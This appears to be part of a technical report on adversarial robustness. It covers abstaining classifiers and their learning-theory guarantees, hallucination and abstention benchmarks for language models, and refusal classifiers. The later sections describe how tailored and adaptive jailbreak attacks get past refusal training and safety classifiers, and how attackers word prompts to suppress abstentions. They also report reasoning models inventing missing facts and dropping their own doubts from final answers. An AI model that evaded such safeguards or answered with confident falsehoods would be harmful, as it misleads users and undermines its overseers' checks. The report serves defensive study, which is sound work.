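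Suppose weight setting A gives the correct class of a training image probability 0.9, but the lower bound on that probability over the ball is 0.2. Setting B gives 0.8, with a lower bound of 0.6. A has the higher ordinary likelihood, but an equal mix of each probability and its bound is 0.55 for A and 0.70 for B, so the posterior shifts towards B. The developer can then sample networks with HMC or use variational inference as usual, and average the bounds to certify the BNN's prediction. The robustness comes from training on the worst case in the ball, as in certified training of ordinary networks, and does not rely on the sampled networks disagreeing about attacked images.

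## Abstaining on inputs of any kind

The methods so far assume that an attacker makes only small changes, but people who evade real image filters don't limit themselves to those. In a 2019 study that Goldwasser and colleagues quote, Yuan and colleagues sorted the visible distortions that get explicit pictures past filters into seven types. The people who made these distortions seemed to use a fixed set of tricks that didn't require gradients.

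If an attacker can submit anything, no classifier can always answer correctly, because the training data may not show how to label some inputs. A classifier that can abstain may still guarantee few errors, and several groups have proved such guarantees, though not for deep networks. For a batch of inputs, the proofs require the learner (the program that chooses the classifier) to examine the whole batch before deciding where to abstain.

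### A contest with no norm ball

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, as long as every human judge agreed which of the two it showed. They wanted to go beyond the norm ball because a defence against small pixel changes doesn't protect against something as simple as a slight rotation.

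A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, which ruled out abstaining on everything. It could abstain on any picture from an attacker, but one wrong answer counted as a defeat. Attackers had the model's code and weights. The first model to go 90 days without a defeat would win half the prize money.

The organisers began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks, two that altered pixels and one that rotated and shifted the pictures. The contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists each model's score on the 80% of pictures on which that model was most confident. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet got 92.2% of the rotated and shifted pictures right, but only 1.6% and 4.0% of those from the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a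 model that scored 100% on all three attacks.

The main contest seems never to have started. In April 2020 the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch, according to a status note in a copy of the repository's page on Ecosyste.ms, a software index. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to a December 2025 listing, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*. The perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of robustness, because Brown and colleagues expected some defences to work against the three known attacks but fail against others.

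### A guarantee for a whole batch

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker submits, whereas 90 days without a defeat would have shown only that nobody had found a picture that fooled the classifier. The learner gets n labelled training inputs from the ordinary distribution P and trains a classifier h. An attacker who knows h and the whole algorithm then takes n ordinary test inputs and replaces as many as they like with any inputs they choose. The learner sees the resulting batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to abstain on.

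Under the third requirement, the learner must give few wrong answers on the altered batch and abstain on few of the original test inputs. Abstentions on the altered batch have no fixed limit, but the learner abstains on at most the share it would have abstained on in the original batch plus the share the attacker replaced. If it would abstain on 2% of the original inputs and the attacker replaces 30% of them, it abstains on at most 32% of the altered batch.

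The guarantee can also hold when abstention does harm. A system trained on light-skinned faces may satisfy both limits even if it abstains on most dark-skinned ones. Goldwasser and colleagues say that nobody should use their method in such a case, and that collecting more varied training data is better.

In the simplest example, each input is a single number. The right label is positive inside some unknown interval and negative everywhere else. Suppose the training data contain positives from 18 to 31, and the nearest negatives are at 10 and 40. Everything between 18 and 31 must be positive, and everything below 10 or above 40 must be negative. The learner can avoid all errors by abstaining between 10 and 18 and between 31 and 40.

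The learner's task is harder if every training example is negative. Suppose these examples lie at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. The positive interval could lie in any of the 19 gaps between them or beyond either end, so a learner that predicted only when certain would have to abstain nearly everywhere. But the interval can be in only one of these 21 regions, since it would otherwise contain a negative example. The learner can therefore predict "negative" in regions with few test inputs and abstain in regions with many. If 40 of 100 test inputs lie between 4 and 5 and each other region contains three, abstaining on the 40 leaves at most three errors.

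### How Rejectron works

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, applies this idea to any class of classifiers that is not too complex. It takes a tolerance ε, which here is a share of the batch, not a distance.

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
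3. If they disagree on no more than a share ε of the batch, stop.
4. Otherwise, abstain wherever h and c disagree, and go back to step 2.

In the interval example, h could be the classifier that always outputs "negative". With ε at 5%, the first search finds an interval between 4 and 5 that covers all 40 crowded test inputs, so Rejectron abstains there. The next search finds disagreement on at most three inputs, and the algorithm stops.

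The true labelling is a member of the class and agrees with h on the training data. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the search in step 2 could pick the true labelling, and the algorithm would not stop. So when it stops, the error is at most ε. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

The training data limits how often Rejectron abstains. Rejectron never abstains on a training input, because h and every c agree there. Ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution, so a rule that accepts all n training inputs is unlikely to reject many of those test inputs. This holds only if the class is simple enough that a rule that rejects many ordinary inputs could not accept all the training inputs by luck.

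The learner can carry out step 2 with ordinary training. It labels each accepted test input with the opposite of h's answer, adds n+1 copies of every training input labeled with h's answer, and trains on the result. Because of the copies, disagreeing with h on a single training input adds more errors than disagreeing with h on all the test inputs could remove.

### The attacker who repeats one error

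Rejectron has to see the test inputs before choosing which to reject, because an attacker who finds one input that the model accepts and misclassifies can fill the whole batch with it. If a model fixes in advance which inputs it will accept, making it more robust doesn't help against this attack unless that removes every such error.

If an attacker fills a batch with copies of one input, a learner that sees the whole batch before labeling it can detect the repetition. The copies are concentrated where there was little or no training data, and some classifier in the class can label them differently from the learned classifier without contradicting a training example. Rejectron then abstains on them. The attacker can still get errors accepted, but only up to a fraction ε of the batch.

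The algorithm needs a batch of inputs, so it is less suited to a filter that must decide at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running it daily on the images that the filter has already handled and sending the rejected ones for inspection.

The attack was tested on handwritten letters from the EMNIST data set. The training data were 56,000 examples of eight lowercase letters. Half of the test set was ordinary. For each letter, the other half contained 3,000 near-copies of one misclassified example, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 levels out of 256.

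SelectiveNet, an existing network that learns when to abstain, abstained on 21% of ordinary letters and 24% of this test set. The paper reports a 76.8% error rate for SelectiveNet, presumably on the altered half alone, since the other half was ordinary. In a second test, where capital letters replaced the near-copies, its error rate was only 0.8%. SelectiveNet could detect unfamiliar shapes but had no way to detect repetition.

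The alternative was a simplified, one-round version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that doesn't use labels to decide where to abstain. It trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstains on inputs that clearly belong to the test set. In both tests, with a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate and abstained on few ordinary letters. But this version lacks the full algorithm's guarantee, and the attacker didn't try to fool the second classifier. Detectors that did well in tests like these have often failed against adaptive attacks.

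### What the guarantee is worth in numbers

The size of ε depends on the VC dimension d, a measure of a class's complexity defined as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because an interval can contain both, either one or neither of two points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. For straight lines that divide a plane, d is 3.

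With probability at least 1−δ, Rejectron keeps both the errors and the abstentions on original inputs below

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

Without constants and logarithms, this is √(d/n). When nobody alters the test inputs, ordinary learning theory gives an error rate of about d/n. If d is 10 and n is 100,000, √(d/n) is 1% and d/n is 0.01%. The omitted factors matter at this size, since the full formula gives 5.9% and a standard bound for unaltered inputs gives about 0.35%.

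The interval example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the learner abstains in any gap with more than k test inputs. It then makes at most k errors, a share of k/n. Fewer than n/k gaps can be that crowded, and each contains roughly 1/n of ordinary inputs, so the learner abstains on at most roughly 1/k of ordinary inputs. Raising k allows more errors but fewer abstentions. The two shares are equal, at 1/√n, when k is √n.

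Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every d there is a class on which any learner's error and abstention rates add up to at least a constant times √(d/n), even with extra unlabelled test inputs. Halving the guaranteed rate therefore takes about four times as many labelled examples, rather than twice as many.

### A fixed price for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get back to the faster rate by changing what counts. They use Chow's scheme, with a fixed cost c for each abstention. If the attacker alters a share s of the batch, the average loss is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

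$$c\,s+\frac{2d\log_2 2n+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The first term is the loss that would result from abstaining on exactly the inputs the attacker had altered. The second is of order d/n. With c at 0.2, 5% of inputs altered, and d and n as before, the bound is about 0.014, of which the first term is 0.01.

Their algorithm chooses abstentions to minimise the worst-case loss, given that any classifier that fits the training data could be the true labelling. The learner already has all the information needed to calculate this.

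In the example with 40 crowded test inputs, answering "negative" everywhere risks 40 errors. Abstaining on all 40 incurs a penalty of 8 and still risks three errors elsewhere, for a total of 11. The best choice is to abstain on 37 of them and answer "negative" on the other three. The positive interval can be in only one region, so the worst case is still three errors, and the total falls to 10.4.

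The lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't apply to Kalai and Kanade's method, because that bound limits abstentions on ordinary inputs separately. Kalai and Kanade minimise the loss on the given batch, regardless of how the rule would treat ordinary inputs outside it. Their guarantee is also weak when much of the batch has been altered. If the attacker alters every input, the bound on the loss is slightly above c, and a program that always abstains would do as well.

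### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems have to respond to each input before seeing the next. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model for this case that Edelman and Goel later used. In each of T rounds, the learner answers or abstains and then learns the true label. The attacker may plant any number of inputs but can't falsify their labels. Abstentions count against the learner only on inputs the attacker didn't plant.

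Suppose each input is a number and the label is positive above some unknown threshold. An attacker who keeps choosing inputs close to the threshold can make a learner that always answers err in a constant share of rounds. A learner that can abstain avoids all mistakes by abstaining between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive. Planted inputs can only narrow this gap. The nth ordinary input falls in the gap only if it is the closest so far on its side of the threshold, which happens with probability at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, the learner therefore abstains on fewer than 30 ordinary inputs on average.

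A learner that answers only when certain fails on intervals, as it did in the batch setting. It has to risk some mistakes and learn a lot from each one. Goel and colleagues assume that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, so it can calculate ρₖ, the probability that the remaining classifiers could label k fresh ordinary inputs in every possible way. For each new input, the learner works out how much each possible label would reduce ρₖ. If neither would reduce it much, the learner abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would reduce ρₖ less, so that if the prediction is wrong, the correct label reduces ρₖ a lot.

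Over T rounds, this learner makes at most d² log T mistakes on average and abstains on at most 6d ordinary inputs. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the limits are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions on ordinary inputs, even if the attacker planted nearly all the inputs.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduce this to about 480 mistakes and two abstentions. The earlier learner works through the values of k one after another, with a separate allowance of mistakes for each. The new one combines them in a single measure of uncertainty about V, the set of classifiers still in play:

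$$\Theta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V)$$

Θ starts at no more than (1+β)^d and never drops below 1. The learner answers only if a mistake would cut Θ by at least a quarter, so it makes at most d·log(1+β)/log(4/3) mistakes. It abstains on at most 2T/β ordinary inputs on average. Setting β to T gives the figures above, and a smaller β allows fewer mistakes and more abstentions.

### When the ordinary distribution is unknown

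Knowing the distribution of ordinary inputs exactly is a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel prove that without it, the number of mistakes plus counted abstentions must grow like √T for some classes, even when d is 1.

The example is a tree in which every node has at least √T branches, where T is the number of rounds. The nodes on one hidden path from the root have positive labels, and all other nodes have negative labels. With a million rounds, the attacker divides time into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. Each block shows random branches from one node on the path, and only one of those branches continues the path. The attacker picks one block at random to hold the ordinary inputs and plants the inputs in all the others.

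The learner can't tell which block is ordinary, so each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as an error. If it answers "negative" on a new branch, the chance is about 1 in 1,000 that the path continues there and the answer is wrong. Either choice therefore adds about 1/1,000 to the expected error each round until the right branch appears, which often never happens. Over a million rounds, the total error is on the order of 1,000. A learner that knew the distribution could use the method of Blanchard and colleagues and expect a total error of at most about 50.

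Until 2026 it was unclear whether a learner without this knowledge could do well on every class with a finite VC dimension. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, showed that it could, at a slow rate, if the attacker fixes all the planted inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then built a learner for the same kind of attacker that, for any α from 0 up to 1, makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) abstentions. They also proved that no learner can beat this trade-off on every class. Choosing α to minimize the combined number of mistakes and abstentions gives a total of about √(dT).

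The learner counts the sets of past inputs whose labels could all change without contradicting the rest. It doesn't estimate ρₖ directly from past inputs, because an attacker can distort such an estimate by planting copies of one input. Copies add nothing to the count, because each copy fixes the label of the others.

The table compares the results for points in a plane divided by a straight line, with d = 3 and a million rounds. It omits constants and, when the distribution is unknown, logarithmic factors.

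| Result | Ordinary distribution | Order of total error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | known | d² log T | 120 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | known | d log T | 40 |
| Edelman and Goel | unknown | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Yu and Blanchard | unknown | d² T^(3/4) | 280,000 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | unknown | √(dT) | 1,700 |

The last two rows assume an attacker who can't react to the learner. The theory is weaker for a white-box adaptive attacker, who can. For linear classifiers with p input numbers, Blanchard and colleagues' bound contains the factor p⁵ log⁵ T. When p is 2 and T is a million rounds, that factor is about 16 million, so the bound is uninformative until the sequence is far longer. Yu and Blanchard left open whether a learner can handle adaptive attackers for every class with a finite VC dimension, and the newer result covers only classes with additional structure.

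### Why the guarantees don't cover deep networks

All of these results assume that the true labelling belongs to a known class whose VC dimension is well below the number of examples. Large neural networks don't meet this condition. A network large enough to fit any labelling of 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so √(d/n) is at least 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

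The guarantees also weaken quickly when no classifier in the class is perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best one is wrong on a share η of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error and abstention rates both stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is 1%.

The labelling must also stay the same between training and use. Goldwasser and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for illegal images, where legality under US law depends only on the image itself, but it would fail if the law changed.

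The online results also need true labels. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a computer processor that guesses which way a program will branch and soon finds out whether it was right. An image filter rarely gets such feedback. Their method still works, with nearly the same guarantee, if the learner sees labels only for the inputs it answers. But where people review only the abstentions, the answered inputs go unlabeled.

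Finally, Rejectron assumes the learner can always find the classifier with the fewest errors. Kalai and Kanade point out that finding it is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, so no known method is fast in every case. Neural networks use gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find that classifier. If the search in step 2 misses a classifier that disagrees with h on many test inputs, Rejectron stops too early and accepts errors, much as PGD can miss an adversarial example.

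Some later algorithms do not need the exact search. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replace it with an easier task, learning when the noise affects only one of the two labels. They also prove that this task is exactly as hard as the original problem, so no easier task can take its place.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that letting the learner reject a whole batch instead of single inputs doesn't make the problem fundamentally easier. Without assumptions about the training inputs, both versions are at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient methods for halfspaces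 and some other basic classes, but Klivans and colleagues note that these methods rely on training inputs that follow a bell curve. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a polynomial to the training labels, then filters the test inputs. Its error bound rises with the training error.

Klivans and colleagues avoid such assumptions for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test batch. With these labels, it can locate the boundary accurately, classify inputs well away from it, and abstain on the rest.

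## Requiring language models to refuse or to say they do not know

Two parts of the earlier requirements are hard to apply to language models because their inputs and outputs are text. First, there is no agreed norm ball for text. Adding "not" can reverse a request, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning, so a limit on altered characters doesn't identify the inputs that should get the same answer. Second, a request can have many acceptable outputs. Two good summaries of a document may not share a sentence, so a tester needs a judge, often another language model, to decide which outputs are wrong.

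A language model can abstain by saying "I don't know" or by refusing a request because the answer would be harmful. A model that should have said "I don't know" gives a confident falsehood instead, but an answer it should have refused to give may be accurate. Measures of uncertainty therefore help little with refusals, because a model can be certain of the instructions it should withhold.

Models released up to 2025 were poor at saying they did not know, even when not under attack, partly because of how developers score them. Refusals have improved more, at least where separate classifiers enforce them, but the most favorable results come from fixed tests.

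### How exam scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations (plausible but false statements) to two stages of development. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They prove that this produces falsehoods even if every statement in the collection is true.

The proof turns the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. The model must then generate false statements at a rate of at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Spelling mistakes are rare because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a model is more likely to get a stranger's birthday wrong because it follows no pattern and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

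For such arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This share estimates how often the model will encounter a fact it has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts corrections, which matter for small collections. With a million training examples, the minimum error rate is only about 8%, and with 100 million it is about 18%.

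The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, as pretrained models tend to be. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since a model that always outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Later training could therefore teach a model to abstain on facts it hasn't learned.

Kalai and colleagues argue that test scoring discourages language models from abstaining. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and any guess with a chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but judging by its grading guide, "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

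Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and tell the model how many. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t), where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p-\frac{t}{1-t}(1-p)$$

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is 4p − 3. An answer that is 90% likely to be right is worth 0.6 points. One that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6, so the model should abstain. The two options are equal at exactly 75%. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.25. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.)

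### What happens when errors count

The same team tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They then added a consistency check in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree.

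The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The error rates are calculated from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1, so rounding may put them off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

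The check removed about two thirds of the errors from the first three models and a third from the fourth. But it also removed some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four. With a penalty of 1 per error, all four models scored higher with the check.

The researchers then stated the scoring in each question, and the check improved every model's score at every penalty from 0 to 9. The result at zero is less impressive because abstaining could not improve a score there, so the check had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

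Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above that level.

The wording of a question also affects how often a model abstains. When the question offered no credit for abstaining, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, presumably because it guessed more often. Guessing is the right response to those instructions. However, an attacker usually writes the prompt, and can therefore word it to prevent some abstentions.

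Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that abstains well when told the penalty for a wrong answer may still misjudge how much an error would harm someone who asks about a medicine without mentioning a penalty. Whoever sets a requirement should test models on prompts with and without a stated penalty.

### Questions that have no answer

A model may also be unable to answer because the question has no answer. "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" cannot be answered without the dog's weight. The example is from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a Meta benchmark with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones.

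The researchers reviewed 82 existing data sets, kept 17 and made three more by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. The 20 data sets cover six situations:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since training
- the answer is a matter of opinion
- the background lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear.

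An output counted as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for example by asking for the missing detail. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A small language model judged the outputs and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so narrow gaps between models mean little.

Across 20 models, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better, although size usually helps on ordinary benchmarks. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

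Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the models they were built from and found an average drop in abstention of 24%. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Sometimes they expressed doubt in the intermediate steps but left it out of the final answer. Allowing more steps generally raised accuracy on solvable problems but reduced abstention further.

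*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but don't abstain in their answers. Their failure to abstain therefore comes at least partly from not using that information.

The scoring argument may explain this. Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with a known answer and reward them for getting it right, so this training does little to teach a model that some problems have none. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of models through successive stages of training and found that the stage with this kind of reward reduced abstention. The link is plausible, but a comparison of existing models can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of everything else that changed.

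A carefully written system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) increased abstention. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores may not apply to current models. According to OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors, especially when reasoning. This is compatible with the benchmark results, since a model can know more facts and still answer questions that lack an essential detail.

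None of these tests included an attacker. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested the confidence that models express in words. Attacks on the prompt distorted this confidence and often also changed the answers, and common defences did little or made matters worse. A stated confidence of 95% is part of the model's output, so an attacker who can influence the rest of the output can influence that too.

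### Refusal as detection

Requiring a model to refuse harmful requests resembles the third requirement from the start of the report, which limits abstentions on ordinary inputs and errors on inputs of any kind. The errors are harmful answers, and the inputs are whatever people type. One difference is that ordinary traffic contains some harmful requests, which the model should refuse, so a refusal counts against the model only if the request was harmless (a false refusal).

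Developers use two kinds of detector. Refusal training teaches the language model itself to decline harmful requests, so the same network must recognise them and answer the rest. Separate classifiers can instead screen the request before the model answers, or monitor the answer as the model produces it and cut it off if it is harmful. An attacker then needs a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past every layer and still produces a useful answer.

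In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained input and output classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

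The 4.4% comes from a fixed set of prompts, and attackers can change theirs after each failure. Even without adapting, an attacker with an independent 4.4% chance on each attempt would succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 89% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the success rate of a single prompt is still a poor measure of how safe a system is from someone who keeps trying.

Anthropic also paid people to attack an earlier version. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none found a single approach that drew out detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests for practical use, so the system that did well against adaptive attackers was not the one with the low rate of false refusals. When Anthropic tested the improved version publicly in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels within days.

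Later work has mainly made the classifiers refuse less real traffic and use less computation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a light check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the computation of a classifier that examined every exchange in full.

Other defences have fared much worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Detectors of adversarial images had also failed against tailored attacks in 2017.

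Even a well-trained filter on requests may also be limited in what it can catch. Gluch and Goldwasser cite a 2025 result by Ball and colleagues, who show for specific language models that no efficient filter can distinguish some harmful prompts from harmless ones. A filter on answers has more information to use, because the attacker needs the harmful content to appear in the answer in some usable form.

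### A task where blocking is not enough

A developer who can't recognise a bad input might still give a good answer to it. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) call a defence detection if it can only flag bad inputs, and mitigation if it can also replace the model's answer. As explained earlier, the two are equivalent for classification, but the proof fails when an input can have many good answers.

The paper constructs a generative task on which mitigation works but detection is impossible, assuming certain cryptographic tools are secure.

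Every input in this task has a level k and includes a short proof that its maker knows k different unforgeable digital signatures. A valid answer is a similar proof for at least k + √k signatures. Ordinary examples supply the signatures, so a model trained on K examples can't answer inputs far above level K. The proofs don't reveal the signatures, so nobody can collect them by reading the model's answers.

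Each valid answer is also a valid input at a higher level, so the attacker starts at level 1 and keeps feeding the model its own answers. If K is a million, the level passes a million after about 2,000 rounds, ignoring constants, and the model fails in one of those rounds. The attacker encrypts the input that caused the failure and submits it.

Half of all ordinary inputs are also encrypted, and encryption hides the level. The detector can't distinguish the attacker's input from an ordinary one, so it can catch the attack only by flagging ordinary inputs as well. A defender who may answer doesn't need to know the level. The defender collects about √K fresh examples, or 1,000 here, adds their signatures to those kept from training, and constructs a higher proof without decrypting the input. This is enough because the attacker can't have gone much beyond the model's limit.

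After the attack, the defender therefore needs only a thousandth as many examples as training required. A detector fails even with far more examples than the trainer had, because it cannot determine an encrypted level from any number of examples.

The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that requests to a chatbot resemble it. But it does rule out a general theorem that any good method for answering attacked prompts can be converted into a good method for detecting them. A requirement that accepts only blocking may therefore exclude a defence that works, such as one that writes a safe answer without deciding whether the user meant harm.

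### Computing after the input arrives

Gluch and Goldwasser revised and retitled the paper in October 2026, with Struss as a third author. The new version instead compares defences by when the defender does its computation. A fixed defence commits to its model and flagging rule before the attacker chooses an input, while an active defence may compute a new answer after seeing the input.

The revision keeps the task based on signatures and adds one based on computing time. In the new task, an input at level k certifies that someone has carried out k steps of a long sequential calculation, and a valid answer must carry it √k steps further. If training takes S steps, an attacker can push any fixed model past its limit by using it roughly √S times. An active defender continues the calculation from where the attacker's input left off, which takes about √S steps. For a training run of a trillion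 steps, each of the defender's answers takes about a million steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

Classification has no such gap. A fixed defence can include the active defender's calculation in its flagging rule and flag any input on which its own label differs from the active defender's. This makes the flagging rule larger, because it must contain the computation for both training and inference.

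The new version also proves that every learnable classification task has either a fixed defence or a transferable attack when one side has roughly the square of the other's computing resources. A transferable attack fools every weaker defender with inputs that look ordinary. With a similar gap in resources, the generative task based on computing time has neither a fixed defence that withstands the attacker nor an attack that defeats all active defenders.

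The definition of a defence is weaker than in 2025 because it no longer limits how often the defender can flag ordinary inputs. Against each attacker, the defence must either answer mostly correctly or flag the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones. A defence could meet this definition while flagging a large share of harmless traffic, which no one running a chatbot would accept.

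Experiments with reasoning models are partly consistent with the theorem. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that giving these models more computation per answer made them more robust to many kinds of attack. Gluch and Goldwasser list the exceptions: attackers who could make the model reason less, attackers who could divert its reasoning, and policies ambiguous enough to exploit. An ambiguous policy resembles the CIFAR-10 images that people couldn't label after an attack, because more computation can't recover the right response if the policy doesn't determine one.

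Two later studies that they cite narrow the finding. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the gains from extra computation depend on hiding the reasoning from the attacker and can reverse when it is visible. McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that extra computation helps mainly on attacks that the model's training already covers. If so, it would strengthen a trained defence but couldn't replace one.

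The theorem doesn't explain these experiments. The active defender in the proof doesn't use the published model and instead does a separate calculation whose result anyone can verify. A reasoning model runs the same network for longer, and an attacker's text can steer each step.

Longer reasoning can also affect the two kinds of abstention differently. It helped OpenAI's models resist many attacks, but it made the models in *AbstentionBench* less likely to abstain when a question had no answer. A developer who increases the reasoning budget to make refusals more reliable should therefore remeasure how often the model answers "I don't know".

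## Choosing the requirement and handling abstentions in use

Test scores show how a model behaves under attack, but not how much robustness a particular organisation needs. That depends on who might attack, what errors and abstentions cost, and what happens to an input after the model declines to answer. An organisation can work through the choice in five steps:

1. List the people who would gain from a wrong answer or an abstention, and the inputs they could submit.
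2. Look for easier ways for them to reach the same goal, and for ways to stop them outside the model.
3. Put a cost on an ordinary error, a successful attack and an abstention. For abstentions, follow the input until someone or something has dealt with it.
4. Estimate what share of inputs attackers send, then add up the expected cost of each candidate model, using results from white-box adaptive attacks.
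5. Require what the cheapest candidate achieves, and redo the sum when the estimates change.

Many organisations will end up using an ordinary model with good controls around it. Robustness and abstention are worthwhile when a successful attack does many times as much harm as an ordinary error, or when attacks are common.

### What attackers can submit

A norm ball describes an attacker who receives an ordinary input and can change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers had to keep their changes invisible, and found no compelling example. Real attackers usually have more freedom. The first two columns of the table follow the paper's classification, and the last gives a requirement that would fit.

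| What the attacker can submit | Example | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that people can't tell from the original | None found | Right answers throughout a small norm ball |
| Any copy with the same content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed off a screen | Right answers after cropping, refilming and similar changes |
| Anything that looks normal to a person | A disguise that must fool a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards | Few errors on realistic disguises |
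| Anything that carries a payload | Spam or malware | Few errors on inputs of any kind |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face | Few errors on inputs of any kind |

Papers on small adversarial changes to inputs often use the example of a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. But someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down.

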